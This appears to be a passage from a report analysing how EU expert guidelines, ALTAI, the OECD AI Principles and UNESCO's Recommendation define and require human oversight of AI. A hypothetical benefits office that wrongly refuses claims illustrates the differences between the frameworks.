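A further rule connects the definitions by requiring, all else being equal, more extensive testing and stricter governance for AI systems over which people can exercise less oversight. The draft had based this rule on how autonomous the system was. The new version is more useful because it covers simple software that nobody supervises as well as sophisticated systems.

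But the rule treats testing and oversight as partial substitutes, although they do different things. Testing can show the benefits office that one in five of the proposed refusals is wrong and help engineers reduce that number, but it cannot identify which of today's applicants is being wrongly refused. An office with a handler in the loop could also argue that it needs less testing, and if she confirms everything unread, the applicants get less testing and no real oversight. To apply the rule safely, an office would have to count only the oversight that its staff actually exercise, and the guidelines give no method for measuring that.

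### The benefits office under each model

In the hypothetical benefits office, the system marks 100 applications a day for refusal, 20 of them wrongly. The three models give different people different chances to address these errors.

| | Human-in-the-loop | Human-on-the-loop | Human-in-command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Case handler | Supervisor, with the supplier's engineers | Head of the office, or the minister |
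| When | Before each letter goes out | During design, then while the system runs | Before purchase and at each later review |
| Information | One applicant's file and the system's verdict | Test results, reassessed samples, appeals | Error rates, costs, effects on applicants, the law |
| Power | Confirm or overturn one refusal | Change the design; pause the system if the office allows it | Restrict, change or end the use; set the handlers' discretion |
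| Errors within reach | Any of the 20, if she reads that file properly | Those with a common cause, and about two a day in a sample | All 20, by keeping refusals away from the system |

Suppose it takes 15 minutes to read a file properly. In eight hours the handler can read 32 of the 100 files, and if she spots every mistake in them, she will save six or seven of the 20 wrongly refused applicants. She must confirm the other 68 refusals unread or let them pile up. Reading everything would take just over three full-time handlers. When the office's managers say that human intervention in every case is impossible, they mean that it costs three salaries. Unlike the objection about emergency brakes, this is an objection about cost, which a ministry can weigh against 5,000 wrong refusals a year.

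The handler could do better than six or seven if the system showed her a confidence score for each file and she started with the lowest scores. That works only if the system tends to give low scores to the files it gets wrong. A system that has a rule wrong will make the same mistake with a high score every time.

The supervisor on the loop is better placed to deal with a mistake of that kind. Suppose 12 of the 20 errors have the same cause: the system treats the end of a seasonal contract as a voluntary resignation. If she and the engineers test the system on old applications that staff decided by hand, they will probably notice that it refuses far too many seasonal workers. Correcting the fault prevents 12 wrong refusals a day, or 3,000 a year, without anybody reading the workers' files. The other eight errors a day, or 2,000 a year, continue because they have unrelated causes, such as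 a misread date or a missing page, and no change to the design removes them all.

If the supervisor misses the fault before launch, her daily sample can still reveal it. But by the end of the first week, about 90 people outside the sample will have received wrong refusals, and she can help them only if the office lets her reopen their cases.

The head of the office can prevent all 20 errors on the first morning by leaving every possible refusal to staff. Staff make mistakes too, though. If they would wrongly refuse five of the same 100 applicants, the decision spares 15 people a day from a wrongful refusal, and the office loses the time the software was meant to save. The head could instead send only seasonal workers' applications to staff, which would deal with the 12. But she would first have to learn of the pattern among seasonal workers, either from the supervisor's tests or from a handler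 who had noticed it.

### A place in the process and authority over it

Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop describe a person's role while a system is running, and human-in-command describes authority over its use. For example, two offices might use the same software and require a handler to approve every refusal. In one, the director tested the software, reviews the results each month and can withdraw it. In the other, the ministry has signed a ten-year contract, and nobody can change the software or stop using it. Both offices have a human in the loop, but only the first has a human in command. A system can also have a human in command but none in the loop, as when a director decides after proper consideration to let a spam filter run without anyone approving its decisions.

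Human-in-command can include either of the other two arrangements, since whoever is in command decides whether to use them. The guidelines obscure this by joining the three approaches with "or", which suggests that an organisation chooses just one. An office that adopts only human-in-command may have an excellent policy on when to use AI but nobody who reads the files.

A person in the loop without command is also in a weak position. The handler's formal power to overturn a refusal has little effect if her manager treats every disagreement as a delay. The 2018 draft said explicitly that users should be allowed to deviate from the system's recommendation. The three definitions of 2019 do not repeat this, and they let whoever is in command decide how much discretion people have. The EESC returned to the point in its opinion on the Commission's plans, *Human-centric artificial intelligence*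 (October 2019). It supported human oversight of machines and added that people must in any event remain free to decide differently from the AI system. It also wanted employers to train workers to stop machines in an emergency.

Human-in-command has the opposite problem, because the person in charge is far from the individual decisions. A minister who reads a report every three months learns of about 1,250 wrong refusals at once, if the report mentions them, and by then the applicants have been without money for up to three months.

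Command is also too easy to claim. Somebody in every organisation that uses AI decided to use it, so almost any company could say that a human is in command. The definition requires more than that decision, because it includes oversight of the system's economic, societal, legal and ethical effects, but it does not specify how often anyone must examine those effects or what they must do if the effects are bad.

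The definitions also overlap. The power to override a decision appears under human-in-command, although it is what a person in the loop most needs. Changing the design falls under human-on-the-loop, but it is also a decision about how to use the system, which falls under human-in-command. A supervisor who can pause the software is arguably both on the loop and in command, so two offices with the same arrangements could correctly describe them in different terms.

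This would be a serious defect in a law, but it matters less in guidance, because the labels are mainly used to make an organisation consider all three places where people can act. Without "command", the benefits office's scheme would leave out the decision to exempt seasonal workers from the system, and without "in the loop" it would miss the eight scattered errors that only someone reading the files can find.

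None of the labels determines who is liable. In the same October opinion, adopted by 198 votes to 1 with 4 abstentions, the EESC warned that oversight of AI systems may not be enough to define who is responsible. Continuing its argument against electronic persons, it asked for clear rules making people or legal entities responsible. If the handler signs a refusal that the software proposed, for example, the office may blame her, she may blame the software, and the supplier may point out that a human approved it.

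### The 2020 assessment list

The guidelines included a list of questions for organisations to check their own AI systems. The group tested a first version between June and December 2019, using questionnaires and 50 in-depth interviews with selected organisations. Muller and the policy researcher Andrea Renda led the work on the final version, the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020). It was published on 17 July 2020. Its glossary repeats the three definitions and defines a "subject" as someone whom an AI system affects, such as the recipient of a benefit.

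An organisation begins the part on oversight by stating whether the system is self-learning or autonomous, and whether a human is in the loop, on the loop or in command. It may choose as many answers as apply, which corrects the impression that the three are alternatives. It then answers four more questions:

- Have the people who oversee the system had specific training in how to do it?
- Are there ways to detect and respond to undesirable effects on users or subjects?
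- Is there a "stop button" or a procedure for safely aborting an operation?
- Has the organisation taken particular measures to control a system that is self-learning or autonomous?

Separate questions on human agency cover whether people know that a decision came from an algorithm and whether the organisation has procedures to prevent users from relying on the system too much. The group recommends that staff who will work with the system help answer them, alongside its designers, lawyers and managers. It also advises assessing the system's effects on fundamental rights beforehand.

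The benefits office could answer all of this satisfactorily and still send out 20 wrong refusals a day. The questions on oversight do not cover how long a handler has for each file or how often she overrules the system. The experts' 2018 draft warned that trustworthy AI is "not about ticking boxes", and the 2020 list carries a disclaimer that passing it guarantees nothing about a system.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes the choice regulators now face between simple checklists, which may be ineffective, and experiments with real overseers, which take far more resources. An experiment would be fairly easy in the benefits office, where the supervisor could slip 20 old applications with known errors into the handler's pile and count how many she overturns. It would be much harder for a company that uses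 AI to choose among job applicants, because nobody knows how well the rejected candidates would have done.

### Critics and defenders of the guidelines

AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that studies automated decision-making, criticised the wider framework during the consultation on the draft. Its *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework* reports complaints that business interests dominated the expert group and that the group had too little time to deliberate before delivering results, while its members met in 14 parallel working groups. Other commenters suspected "ethics-washing", the use of voluntary principles to prevent binding rules.

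Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group for the Commission, answers several of these complaints in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. She concedes that the nine-month deadline was very short and that members criticised it. On business influence, she replies that the group had to adopt the text by consensus, so no faction could impose its views. She adds that on the most controversial points, members often did not divide according to the interests they represented. All of them signed the text, although they did not necessarily agree with every sentence.

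This is a good defence against the charge of capture, but consensus may also explain why the oversight requirement is so flexible. 52 people can agree more easily on a list of three approaches than on which uses of AI need a person to approve every decision. Under the guidelines, the degree of oversight can depend on the application and its risk, and the choice is left to the organisation, which will usually pay for the handlers.

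Smuha points out that the guidelines lack legal force because the Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines and an expert group has no power to make law. She argues that ethics and law complement each other and neither can replace the other. The group's later work supports her view. In June 2019 it advised the EU to consider binding duties for AI systems that could significantly affect people's lives, including oversight before they come into use. Article 14 of the AI Act eventually made human oversight compulsory for high-risk systems.

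## The OECD AI Principles: from human determination to human agency and oversight

On 22 May 2019, just over six weeks after the EU's expert group published its guidelines, the OECD's Council adopted the Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence. It contains five principles for everyone involved in AI and five recommendations for governments. The OECD calls all ten its AI Principles. The OECD first asked for a capacity for "human determination", which sounds stricter than the EU experts' "human agency and oversight". Five years later, it adopted the experts' phrase.

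### The two versions of Principle 1.2

Under Principle 1.2, AI actors (the organisations and individuals actively involved in building or running AI) should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values. Paragraph (b) covers how they should do this. The OECD (2024) reprinted the 2019 wording in its *Report on the Implementation of the OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence*, shortly before the Council revised it on 3 May 2024.

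| Principle 1.2(b) | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who should act | AI actors | AI actors |
| Example of a safeguard | "capacity for human determination" | "capacity for human agency and oversight" |
| Risks it names | None | Use outside the intended purpose, intentional misuse, unintentional misuse |
| Qualifiers | Appropriate to the context; consistent with the state of the art | The same |

Both versions introduce the human role with the words "such as", so it is only an example of a safeguard. An organisation that protected people's rights by other means could argue that it followed the principle. Both versions also refer only to a capacity, so a handler in the benefits office who can overturn refusals provides it even on a day when she overturns none.

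By "human determination", the OECD seems to have meant something close to a determination in benefits law, which is an official's decision on a claim. The OECD's rationale for the 2019 principle explains the term as a "human in the loop" but also mentions "human intervention and oversight", so the term was never precise. UNESCO still uses "determination" in its Recommendation.

The 2024 phrase is broader but weaker on individual decisions. If the benefits office sends out all 100 refusals a day automatically and a supervisor reassesses ten of them, nobody determines the other 90. The office would have trouble meeting the 2019 wording as the OECD explained it, but under the 2024 wording it could reasonably claim to exercise oversight. "Agency" also covers the applicants, so an office that conceals its software from them arguably falls short even if its handlers check every file. Both conclusions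 rest on the ordinary meaning of the words, because the Recommendation defines five terms, including "AI system" and "stakeholders", but neither "agency" nor "oversight".

*The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles* (Giardini and Fritz, 2024) describes the amendments to Principle 1.2 as substantial and those to the other principles as minor. To explain why the Council should add a reference to misuse, the OECD's report warns that people can repurpose AI systems for tasks their designers never intended, that malicious actors can exploit them, and that misuse can happen by accident. The report does not explain why the Council should drop the word "determination".

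The housing department might use the benefits office's scores to decide which tenants to investigate, which is outside the system's intended purpose. An official might intentionally misuse the system by entering false data to get a neighbour's claim refused, and a handler might unintentionally misuse it by taking a low confidence score as a sign of fraud. A handler who reads each file might notice the false data but would not see how the housing department uses the scores. To address these risks, somebody has to oversee how people use the system as well as what it produces.

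The qualifier "appropriate to the context" sensibly lets a film service and a benefits office make different arrangements. But the Recommendation does not list contexts or name anyone to judge what is appropriate. The office could say that checking a sample of ten files is enough because applicants can appeal, and the 20 people it wrongly refuses could reply that they cannot pay their rent while they wait for an appeal.

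The phrase "consistent with the state of the art" can either raise or lower the standard. Organisations should adopt better methods of checking as they become available. But where no good method exists, an organisation can provide weak oversight and still follow the principle, whereas a stricter rule would bar it from using the system.

### Override, repair and decommissioning

The 2019 version of Principle 1.4, on robustness, security and safety, did not mention stopping a system. The OECD's report proposed an addition in light of the debate about people losing control of AI, a main topic at the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The new paragraph, 1.4(b), calls for mechanisms to ensure that AI systems that risk causing undue harm or show undesired behaviour can be "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed".

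The office would override the system by reversing a refusal, repair it by correcting the rule that treats the end of a seasonal contract as a resignation, and decommission it by ending its use. The word "safely" is important because if an office that has dismissed most of its case handlers just switched the software off, every applicant would have to wait for a decision, including those the system would have approved. The office has to keep enough trained staff, or another system, to take over.

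Since a risk of harm is enough, the office should prepare these mechanisms before the first wrong refusal. But the Recommendation does not define "undue", and the paragraph calls for mechanisms only "as appropriate".

The OECD's background note on the Recommendation says that overriding, repair and decommissioning happen "by human interaction". The principle does not contain these words, and the note is not part of the text the Council adopted. Read literally, 1.4(b) would therefore allow an automatic cut-off. The office could program its software to suspend all refusals, with no one present, if the software marked more than 150 applications in a day.

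For a system that acts within milliseconds, an automatic cut-off may protect people better than a supervisor with a stop button. But the cut-off responds only to problems that somebody anticipated. The 20 wrong refusals are part of the benefits system's normal daily output and would never trigger the cut-off. The case for giving people the power to stop the system depends on reading 1.4(b) together with 1.2(b), and the Recommendation says that the principles "should be considered as a whole".

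### Explanations and records

Principle 1.3 helps people affected by an AI system find its errors. Under the 2024 text, AI actors should explain the data, factors or logic behind an output in plain language where this is "feasible and useful", so that people can understand the output. They should also give anyone harmed by the output the information needed to challenge it. In the 2019 text, the plain explanation was meant to be the basis for that challenge. The 2024 text links it to understanding instead, although Giardini and Fritz describe the change the other way round. An organisation could therefore decide that a plain explanation is not feasible and give applicants only a list of the data it used.

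Challenges also help overseers, because each successful one reveals an error that the handler missed. But Principle 1.3 covers only information. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it has no provision for hearing the challenge or correcting the decision.

Principle 1.5 makes AI actors accountable for the proper functioning of their systems, according to their roles. They should keep datasets, processes and decisions traceable, so that someone can analyse the outputs and answer questions about them. They should also manage risks throughout the system's life. In 2024 the Council moved traceability and risk management here from Principle 1.4 because the OECD concluded that they apply to all five principles.

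Traceability would let the supervisor in the benefits office confirm her suspicion about seasonal workers. She needs to know what data the system read in each case, which version of the software was running and whether a handler changed the result. If the supplier holds these records, she needs its help, and the 2024 text mentions co-operation with suppliers. Like the EU experts' definitions, the principle does not settle who is liable for a wrong refusal.

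### Four levels of autonomy

The Recommendation does not use terms such as "human-in-the-loop", but the OECD (2022) defined them in its *Framework for the Classification of AI Systems*, a tool to help policymakers describe particular uses of AI. One of the framework's criteria is action autonomy, the degree to which a system can act on its own output without a person. It has four levels, which the OECD took from research on aviation.

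| Action autonomy | What happens to the output | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| None ("human support") | A person uses or disregards it at will | The handler decides every application and consults the system if she likes |
| Low ("human-in-the-loop") | The system acts on it if a person agrees | The refusal waits for her signature |
| Medium ("human-on-the-loop") | The system acts on it unless a person vetoes it | The refusal goes out at five o'clock unless she stops it |
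| High ("human-out-of-the-loop") | The system acts on it without human involvement | The refusal goes out at once |

These definitions are stricter than those of the EU's expert group, so two governments could correctly describe the same office in different ways. For example, an office that sends its letters at five o'clock has a human in the loop under the EU definition, but only a human on the loop under the OECD's.

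The OECD tested the framework on several examples, including software that scores loan applicants. An early OECD post noted that loan decisions use essentially the same technology as film recommendations, but that errors have much more serious consequences for borrowers. In the loan-scoring example, the user is a bank employee with no expertise in AI, nobody can opt out, and the system serves a critical function.

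The OECD published two different ratings of the credit-scoring system's autonomy. Its full report rates it low, which means a person must agree before the system acts. *Enabling effective AI policies* (2022), the slides from the framework's launch on 22 February, rates it "Medium (human on-the-loop)". People who tried out the framework in a survey also disagreed. Of the 26 who fully classified the system, no more than half chose any one of the three answers about its autonomy.

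The problem is probably that the example describes the software but not the bank's procedure. The same score could inform a clerk who makes her own decision or trigger a refusal that nobody at the bank checks. The OECD concluded from the survey that the framework suits specific applications better than generic systems. A law that attached duties to these levels would have to classify each bank's use of the software separately.

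Even a full description of the procedure would not show how much the clerk contributes. In the SCHUFA case, a low score nearly always led to a refusal. If a clerk had signed each refusal, the system would still have low autonomy on the OECD's scale, because the scale records who has the power to act. A regulator would also need to know how often people use that power.

Human-in-command does not appear on the scale because the scale describes how a single output becomes an action. Someone in command decides whether to have the system at all, and can choose any of the four levels. The Recommendation covers parts of this role, particularly in its provisions on decommissioning and risk management. But none of the five principles expressly calls for an organisation to justify using AI, so the head of the benefits office could follow them without asking whether software should propose refusals.

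### Adherence and the G20

A government that adheres to the Recommendation makes a political commitment to promote and implement its five principles and to carry out its five recommendations on national policy. Those recommendations cover research, the wider AI economy, regulation, skills and international co-operation, and do not mention human oversight. A ministry that uses AI to run a benefits system should therefore promote human oversight elsewhere, as part of the government, and provide it in its own system, as an AI actor.

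By December 2023, the OECD's 38 members and eight other countries (Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine) had adhered to the Principles. The EU's joining brought the total to 47 when the OECD announced the revision in May 2024 (OECD, 2024). *Evolving with innovation*, an OECD post about the update, argues that non-binding principles let countries adapt them to local conditions at a manageable pace.

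In June 2019, G20 leaders meeting in Osaka welcomed the G20 AI Principles, which draw on the OECD Recommendation. This extended the text's reach to China, India and Russia, which belong to the G20 but were not among the 47 adherents. The G20 principles are based on the 2019 text, so the OECD's later revision did not by itself change what the leaders had welcomed.

There is less evidence that adherence has produced human oversight. By January 2024 the OECD's database held 1,020 policy initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, but governments report these themselves, and the count does not measure their effects. The OECD's report sorts its examples for Principle 1.2 under five headings, none of which is about human determination: human rights, privacy, quality labels, bias and democratic values. Most of the measures were non-binding, although the Netherlands had made a fundamental rights assessment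 mandatory when public authorities use algorithms.

The OECD has influenced binding law more directly through its definition of an AI system, which the EU adopted in the AI Act. The definition helps determine which software Article 14 can cover.

### The 2026 due diligence guidance

The OECD (2026) gave companies more practical advice in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, which two of its committees approved in January. Due diligence here means identifying harm that a company's activities or business partners might cause, addressing it, and reporting the results. The OECD says all its members, 17 partner governments and the EU support the guidance. The guidance is voluntary and presents its examples as suggestions, not a checklist.

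The advice on human oversight is spread through the examples rather than given its own chapter, and most of it is for companies that develop or operate AI systems. They should review how people will use and oversee the output, and set up ways to appeal against it, override it and deactivate a system that does not perform as intended. They should also be open about human review of significant decisions. Before launch, they could prepare a response plan that sets out which decisions to automate and which to leave to human operators, who has authority, and whether the plan is binding.

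One passage, based on a 2025 OECD paper about reporting AI incidents, covers what a company should do after suspending a system. The company should test the system extensively before using it again, ideally with outsiders involved, and apply a high standard if the system has proved capable of causing harm. If the system cannot be adequately repaired, the company should consider alternatives such as decommissioning it. This fills a gap in Principle 1.4(b), which covers stopping a system but not the conditions for restarting it.

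Companies that only use AI, such as a bank that buys credit-scoring software, get much less advice on checking individual decisions. The examples for them concern consulting workers, testing the system independently and telling people when AI has contributed to an output. Other examples apply to every company and fit human-in-command more closely. They include making senior managers responsible for due diligence, planning for failures and preparing to phase systems out safely. A bank could follow all of these examples without knowing whether its clerks ever disagree with a score.

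The guidance also contains tables that match its six steps to provisions in other frameworks. The tables list the human oversight section of Canada's voluntary code and the section of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) guide on choosing the level of human involvement. They also list AI Act articles on risk management, transparency and monitoring, but omit Article 14, the Act's main provision on human oversight.

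In *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, OECD Watch, which represents civil society groups, is disappointed that the OECD's guidance does not identify the many risks of AI to people and the environment, but still considers it a useful resource. The OECD avoided a fixed list of risks so that the guidance would not go out of date. It did include examples of high-risk uses from other frameworks, such as recruitment, credit scoring and access to essential services, but a company still has to work out what kind of oversight each one needs.

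People can at least complain if a company ignores the advice. Governments that support the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies maintain national contact points, where any person or organisation can bring a case. The contact point offers mediation, publishes a final statement and can make recommendations. The OECD expects the new guidance to inform the contact points' work. An applicant whom the benefits office wrongly refused could bring a case against a multinational company that supplied the software, but the guidance is written for companies, not for the office.

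## The UNESCO Recommendation: final human decisions on life, death and irreversible harm

The OECD leaves each organisation to work out which decisions need a person, while UNESCO's Recommendation identifies some of them, including those about life and death and those whose effects are hard to undo. The main rules are in three of its 141 paragraphs. Paragraph 26, on proportionality, covers the decisions themselves, and paragraphs 35 and 36, under the heading "Human oversight and determination", cover responsibility and control. All three use "should", and member states apply them voluntarily.

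### Paragraph 26: decisions that need a person

Paragraph 26 first sets conditions for choosing to use AI at all. A system should be proportionate to a legitimate aim, not violate human rights, suit its context and rest on "rigorous scientific foundations". If the benefits office bought software marketed as detecting lies from applicants' voices, the software would probably fail the last condition, however carefully the handlers checked the results.

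The UNESCO Recommendation states that "final human determination should apply" where a decision is understood to have an impact that is "irreversible or difficult to reverse", or where a situation may involve life and death decisions.

Refusing someone unemployment benefit may fall under paragraph 26, because the paragraph concerns the impact of a decision. The office can quickly reverse the refusal and pay the arrears, but a family evicted after three months without rent money does not get its home back when the arrears arrive. On this reading, a person should decide at least the refusals of applicants who have no savings. However, the paragraph applies where the impact is "understood" to be irreversible or difficult to reverse, and it does not specify whose understanding counts. An office that has never looked into the impact of its refusals could argue that the requirement does not apply.

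The word "final" is also ambiguous. The office could let its software refuse people and argue that the official who hears appeals makes the final decision. That would defeat the purpose, because the family may lose its home before the appeal and many wrongly refused applicants never appeal. To protect them, a person has to decide before the harm happens. Read this way, paragraph 26 comes close to requiring a human in the loop in the stricter sense of prior approval. An office that sends its letters at five o'clock unless a handler objects would not comply.

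Paragraph 26 sets no standard for how the person decides. Before EU regulators accept a decision as human, they expect the reviewer to have authority, competence and the relevant data. The Recommendation has no equivalent test, so a case handler who signs refusals without reading them has arguably still made the final human determination in each case.

The paragraph ends with advice against using AI for mass surveillance or social scoring (rating people on their general conduct). Human approval does not create an exception, so an office that scores applicants on their friends and shopping habits should stop even if an employee approves every score.

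### Paragraph 35: responsibility and public oversight

Paragraph 35 asks member states to ensure that people can always trace ethical and legal responsibility for an AI system to "physical persons or to existing legal entities". This covers every stage of the system's life, from research to dismantling, and cases where someone seeks a remedy. It therefore applies to the supplier's engineers as well as the office.

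The word "existing" excludes the electronic persons that the European Parliament had suggested in 2017. Paragraph 68 is explicit that states should not give AI systems legal personality. The governments that negotiated the text had a strong consensus on this, according to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021). Japan commented that it was important to keep the discussion open, because there was no international agreement and the question might matter later.

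Paragraph 35 ensures that somebody can be held responsible, but does not determine who. The office, the handler and the supplier could still blame one another for a wrong refusal. Paragraph 42 adds only that responsibility should correspond to each party's role.

Under paragraph 35, human oversight includes "inclusive public oversight, as appropriate" as well as oversight by individuals. This follows from responsibility for a system's whole life, since a case handler cannot also supervise the research and the purchase. Under paragraph 62, states that acquire AI for uses that affect human rights, including welfare, should provide ways for oversight authorities to monitor its social and economic impact. Such an authority could compare refusals across the country and notice that seasonal workers fare badly, which a handler who sees one file at a time might miss. The EU's experts also mentioned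 public enforcers, but UNESCO includes public oversight in the meaning of human oversight.

### Paragraph 36: ceding control

Under paragraph 36, people can use AI systems because they are effective, but only people can decide to hand over control "in limited contexts", and no AI system can take the place of "ultimate human responsibility and accountability". This describes human-in-command without using the term. For example, the head of the benefits office may let software approve the clear cases because it is faster, but remains answerable for the approvals.

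Paragraph 57 turns this into a procedure for public authorities. They should first assess whether AI is appropriate for the task and, if so, which method to use. They should also assess whether the system would violate the state's human rights obligations and, if so, prohibit its use. Under the Recommendation, the head of the office should therefore ask whether software should propose refusals at all, a question the OECD principles do not expressly raise.

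The phrase "in limited contexts" is less helpful, because the Recommendation does not define it. A government could hand AI systems control of unemployment benefit this year, pensions next year and tax the year after, and describe each as a limited context.

### "Final human determination" and "as a rule"

Paragraph 36 ends by stating that, "as a rule", people should not cede life and death decisions to AI systems. This wording allows exceptions, which is hard to reconcile with paragraph 26, where none are mentioned. Taken literally, the two paragraphs would give stricter protection to someone facing eviction, whose case falls only under paragraph 26, than to someone facing death.

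One solution is to look for the human decision earlier. When a car brakes by itself to avoid a pedestrian, nobody approves the braking, but engineers decided beforehand when the car should brake. If that counts as the final human determination, the paragraphs are consistent. But paragraph 26 would then have almost no effect, because a minister who approved the benefits software could claim to have determined every refusal in advance.

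Paragraph 26 is more sensibly read as the general rule, with the exceptions in paragraph 36 reserved for situations where waiting for a person would itself cause deaths. This reading would allow automatic braking, but it would not allow a hospital to let software choose transplant patients just to avoid waiting for a committee meeting. The Recommendation gives this reading some support. Under paragraph 140, readers should understand the text as a whole. Under paragraph 11, its principles may conflict, in which case people should assess the context and take proportionality and human rights into account.

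The Recommendation does not list the exceptions or specify who may grant them. Armed forces could argue that a weapon must fire faster than its operator can think, because delay leads to soldiers' deaths. The Recommendation does not settle that case. Its 2020 draft named "weaponization" among the ethical issues that AI raises, but the adopted text refers to "dual use", meaning technology with both civilian and military uses, and covers only matters within UNESCO's mandate.

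### What changed between the drafts

The mismatch between the two paragraphs arose late in the drafting. UNESCO's Director-General appointed 24 independent experts in March 2020, and by 15 May they had produced the *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020), which had no rule on life and death. A public consultation that summer drew more than 50,000 comments. The experts then added a rule limited to life and death decisions in the *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), dated 7 September. Governments approved the third text, the *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), on 25 June 2021, and the General Conference adopted the Recommendation in November without changing the wording of these paragraphs.

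| Subject | May 2020 | September 2020 | June 2021 and adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| What needs justifying (para. 26) | The AI method | The AI method | The use of AI, and the method |
| Where a person has the final decision (para. 26) | No rule | Life and death decisions | Also effects that are irreversible or hard to reverse |
| Attributing responsibility (para. 35) | "should always be possible" | "must always be possible" | Member states "should ensure" that it is possible |
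| Public oversight (para. 35) | Included | Included "as appropriate" | "inclusive", and "as appropriate" |
| Relying on AI (para. 36) | People "would have to share control" | People "would have to rely" on it | People "would choose to rely" on it |
| Ceding life and death decisions (para. 36) | No rule | No rule | Not "as a rule" |

The new wording of paragraph 26 matters most because few decisions in offices, banks or schools are about life and death, but many are hard to reverse. The change came during negotiations in spring 2021. On 30 April, the human rights organisation Global Partners Digital (GPD) still quoted the narrow version in *UNESCO’s Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021), and objected that a human should also make the final decision wherever AI seriously affects someone's human rights, for example when a court sentences an offender.

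Governments discussed more than 300 amendments to paragraphs 26 to 134 over 12 days that spring. The rapporteur's report describes several disputes but does not record who proposed widening paragraph 26 or adding "as a rule" to paragraph 36.

The small change from "would have to" to "would choose to" is useful because it treats reliance on AI as a choice that somebody made and can be asked to defend. Under the earlier wording, an office could present its software as a necessity for which nobody was to blame. In paragraph 35, governments softened "must" to "should", but they also made member states responsible for ensuring that the requirement is met. The experts' drafts had not assigned that responsibility to anyone.

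In a second post that August, GPD called the language on human oversight insufficient and asked for human determination wherever an AI decision may produce legal effects or have serious implications for human rights. This resembles the threshold in Article 22 of the GDPR. The criticism is a little harsh, because GPD quotes only the sentence in paragraph 36. Paragraph 26 is wider and covers much of what GPD had asked for in April, since the harm of a wrongful prison sentence is irreversible. But a decision with legal effects that the authority can easily undo, such as a small parking fine, would require human determination under GPD's test and not under UNESCO's.

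Russia, China and other states proposed further technical amendments at the General Conference in November, according to a briefing by Japan's communications ministry, *UNESCOのAI倫理勧告* (2022). Many other countries welcomed the text, and the conference adopted it without changing its substance.

### A reviewer who can correct the decision

Under paragraph 38, people should know when AI has made or informed a decision, and should be able to ask for an explanation. If the decision affects their rights and freedoms, they should have access to the reasons and be able to make submissions to a designated staff member who can review and correct it.

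The words "informed by" make this provision broader than Article 22 of the GDPR, much as "taken or supported" does in the Platform Work Directive. An applicant could still ask for the reasons and a review even if a human handler had signed the refusal. The reviewer must also be able to correct the decision, so a call centre that can only repeat the refusal is not enough.

The September 2020 draft had instead given people a "right to be aware" of decisions based on algorithms, but designated no reviewer. According to UNESCO's rapporteur, some governments preferred to keep to the rights listed in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and the negotiators agreed to remove the language of rights from this passage. Because no court enforces the Recommendation, removing the word "right" probably makes little difference to applicants. A reviewer who can change the decision helps them more, provided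 they know they can ask for a review.

Under paragraph 127, member states should also ensure that people can easily tell whether they are dealing with a living being or an AI system, and that they can refuse the AI system and request human intervention. An applicant could use this to reach a person earlier, instead of dealing with the office's chatbot, but it would not stop the system from assessing the claim.

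### Health care, courts and schools

The strictest rule covers health care. Under paragraph 123(e), states that regulate medical AI should ensure that humans "always" take the final decision on diagnosis and treatment, though AI may assist them. This applies to a mild rash as well as to cancer. If software cleared normal X-rays by itself and sent only the suspicious ones to a radiologist, it would make the final diagnosis for most patients. That would conflict with the paragraph even if the software missed fewer tumours than radiologists do.

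Devices that treat people continuously are a harder case. An automatic insulin pump adjusts the dose many times a day, and nobody could sensibly approve each adjustment. The doctor who prescribes the pump and sets its limits has arguably made the treatment decision, and the pump carries it out. This argument about earlier human decisions is stronger here than for a minister who approves benefits software without knowing any of the applicants, because the doctor decides for one known patient and can change the settings at the next appointment.

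Paragraph 63, on the courts, is less specific. If judges use AI in their deliberations, states should uphold "the principle of human oversight" and protect judicial independence and fundamental rights. The paragraph does not expressly require a human judge to decide the case. That requirement follows from paragraph 26, at least for prison sentences, the removal of children and other rulings that are hard to reverse. A small claims court that let software decide disputes over 50 euros, with a judge available on appeal, might comply with both paragraphs.

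For schools, paragraph 104 calls for strict requirements on AI that monitors pupils, assesses their abilities or predicts their behaviour, and for AI to support learning "without reducing cognitive abilities". It does not require a teacher to make the final decision, so here too that requirement has to come from paragraph 26. A teacher can correct a wrong homework mark the following week, but a pupil may lose a university place because of a wrong exam grade.

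UNESCO has since published guidance on generative AI in education and research (2023) and on AI in courts and tribunals (2025). Like the Recommendation, neither document is legally binding.

### The two assessments

The Recommendation tasked UNESCO with developing two tools, both published in 2023. A country can use the readiness assessment to judge how prepared it is to apply the Recommendation, for example in its laws, institutions, education and infrastructure. Public authorities are meant to use the ethical impact assessment to examine AI systems themselves, so that they can predict and avoid harm.

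According to the Recommendation, an ethical impact assessment should establish oversight mechanisms that let people audit a system, trace its results and bring in outside reviewers. It should also help citizens take part. Where a system could threaten human rights, developers should test it broadly before release, in real-world conditions if necessary. If the benefits office tested its software on a few hundred real applications and consulted seasonal workers, it would have a good chance of discovering, before anyone lost money, that the system treats the end of a seasonal contract as a resignation.

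In paragraph 51, the Recommendation also asks governments, companies and civil society to investigate how AI recommendations affect people's autonomy in making decisions. This is close to a request for research on automation bias, although the Recommendation does not use the term. Such research could show whether a final human determination has any practical value.

Both tools remained optional after the negotiations. Russia argued that they should be available only "upon request" and that evaluation was not UNESCO's job. Many governments disagreed, but noted that the text already limited UNESCO's help to "interested Member States". In their September draft, the experts had also called for public authorities' impact assessments to be open to the public. The adopted text adds "where appropriate", so an authority that does not want to publish its error rate can easily decide that publication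 is inappropriate.

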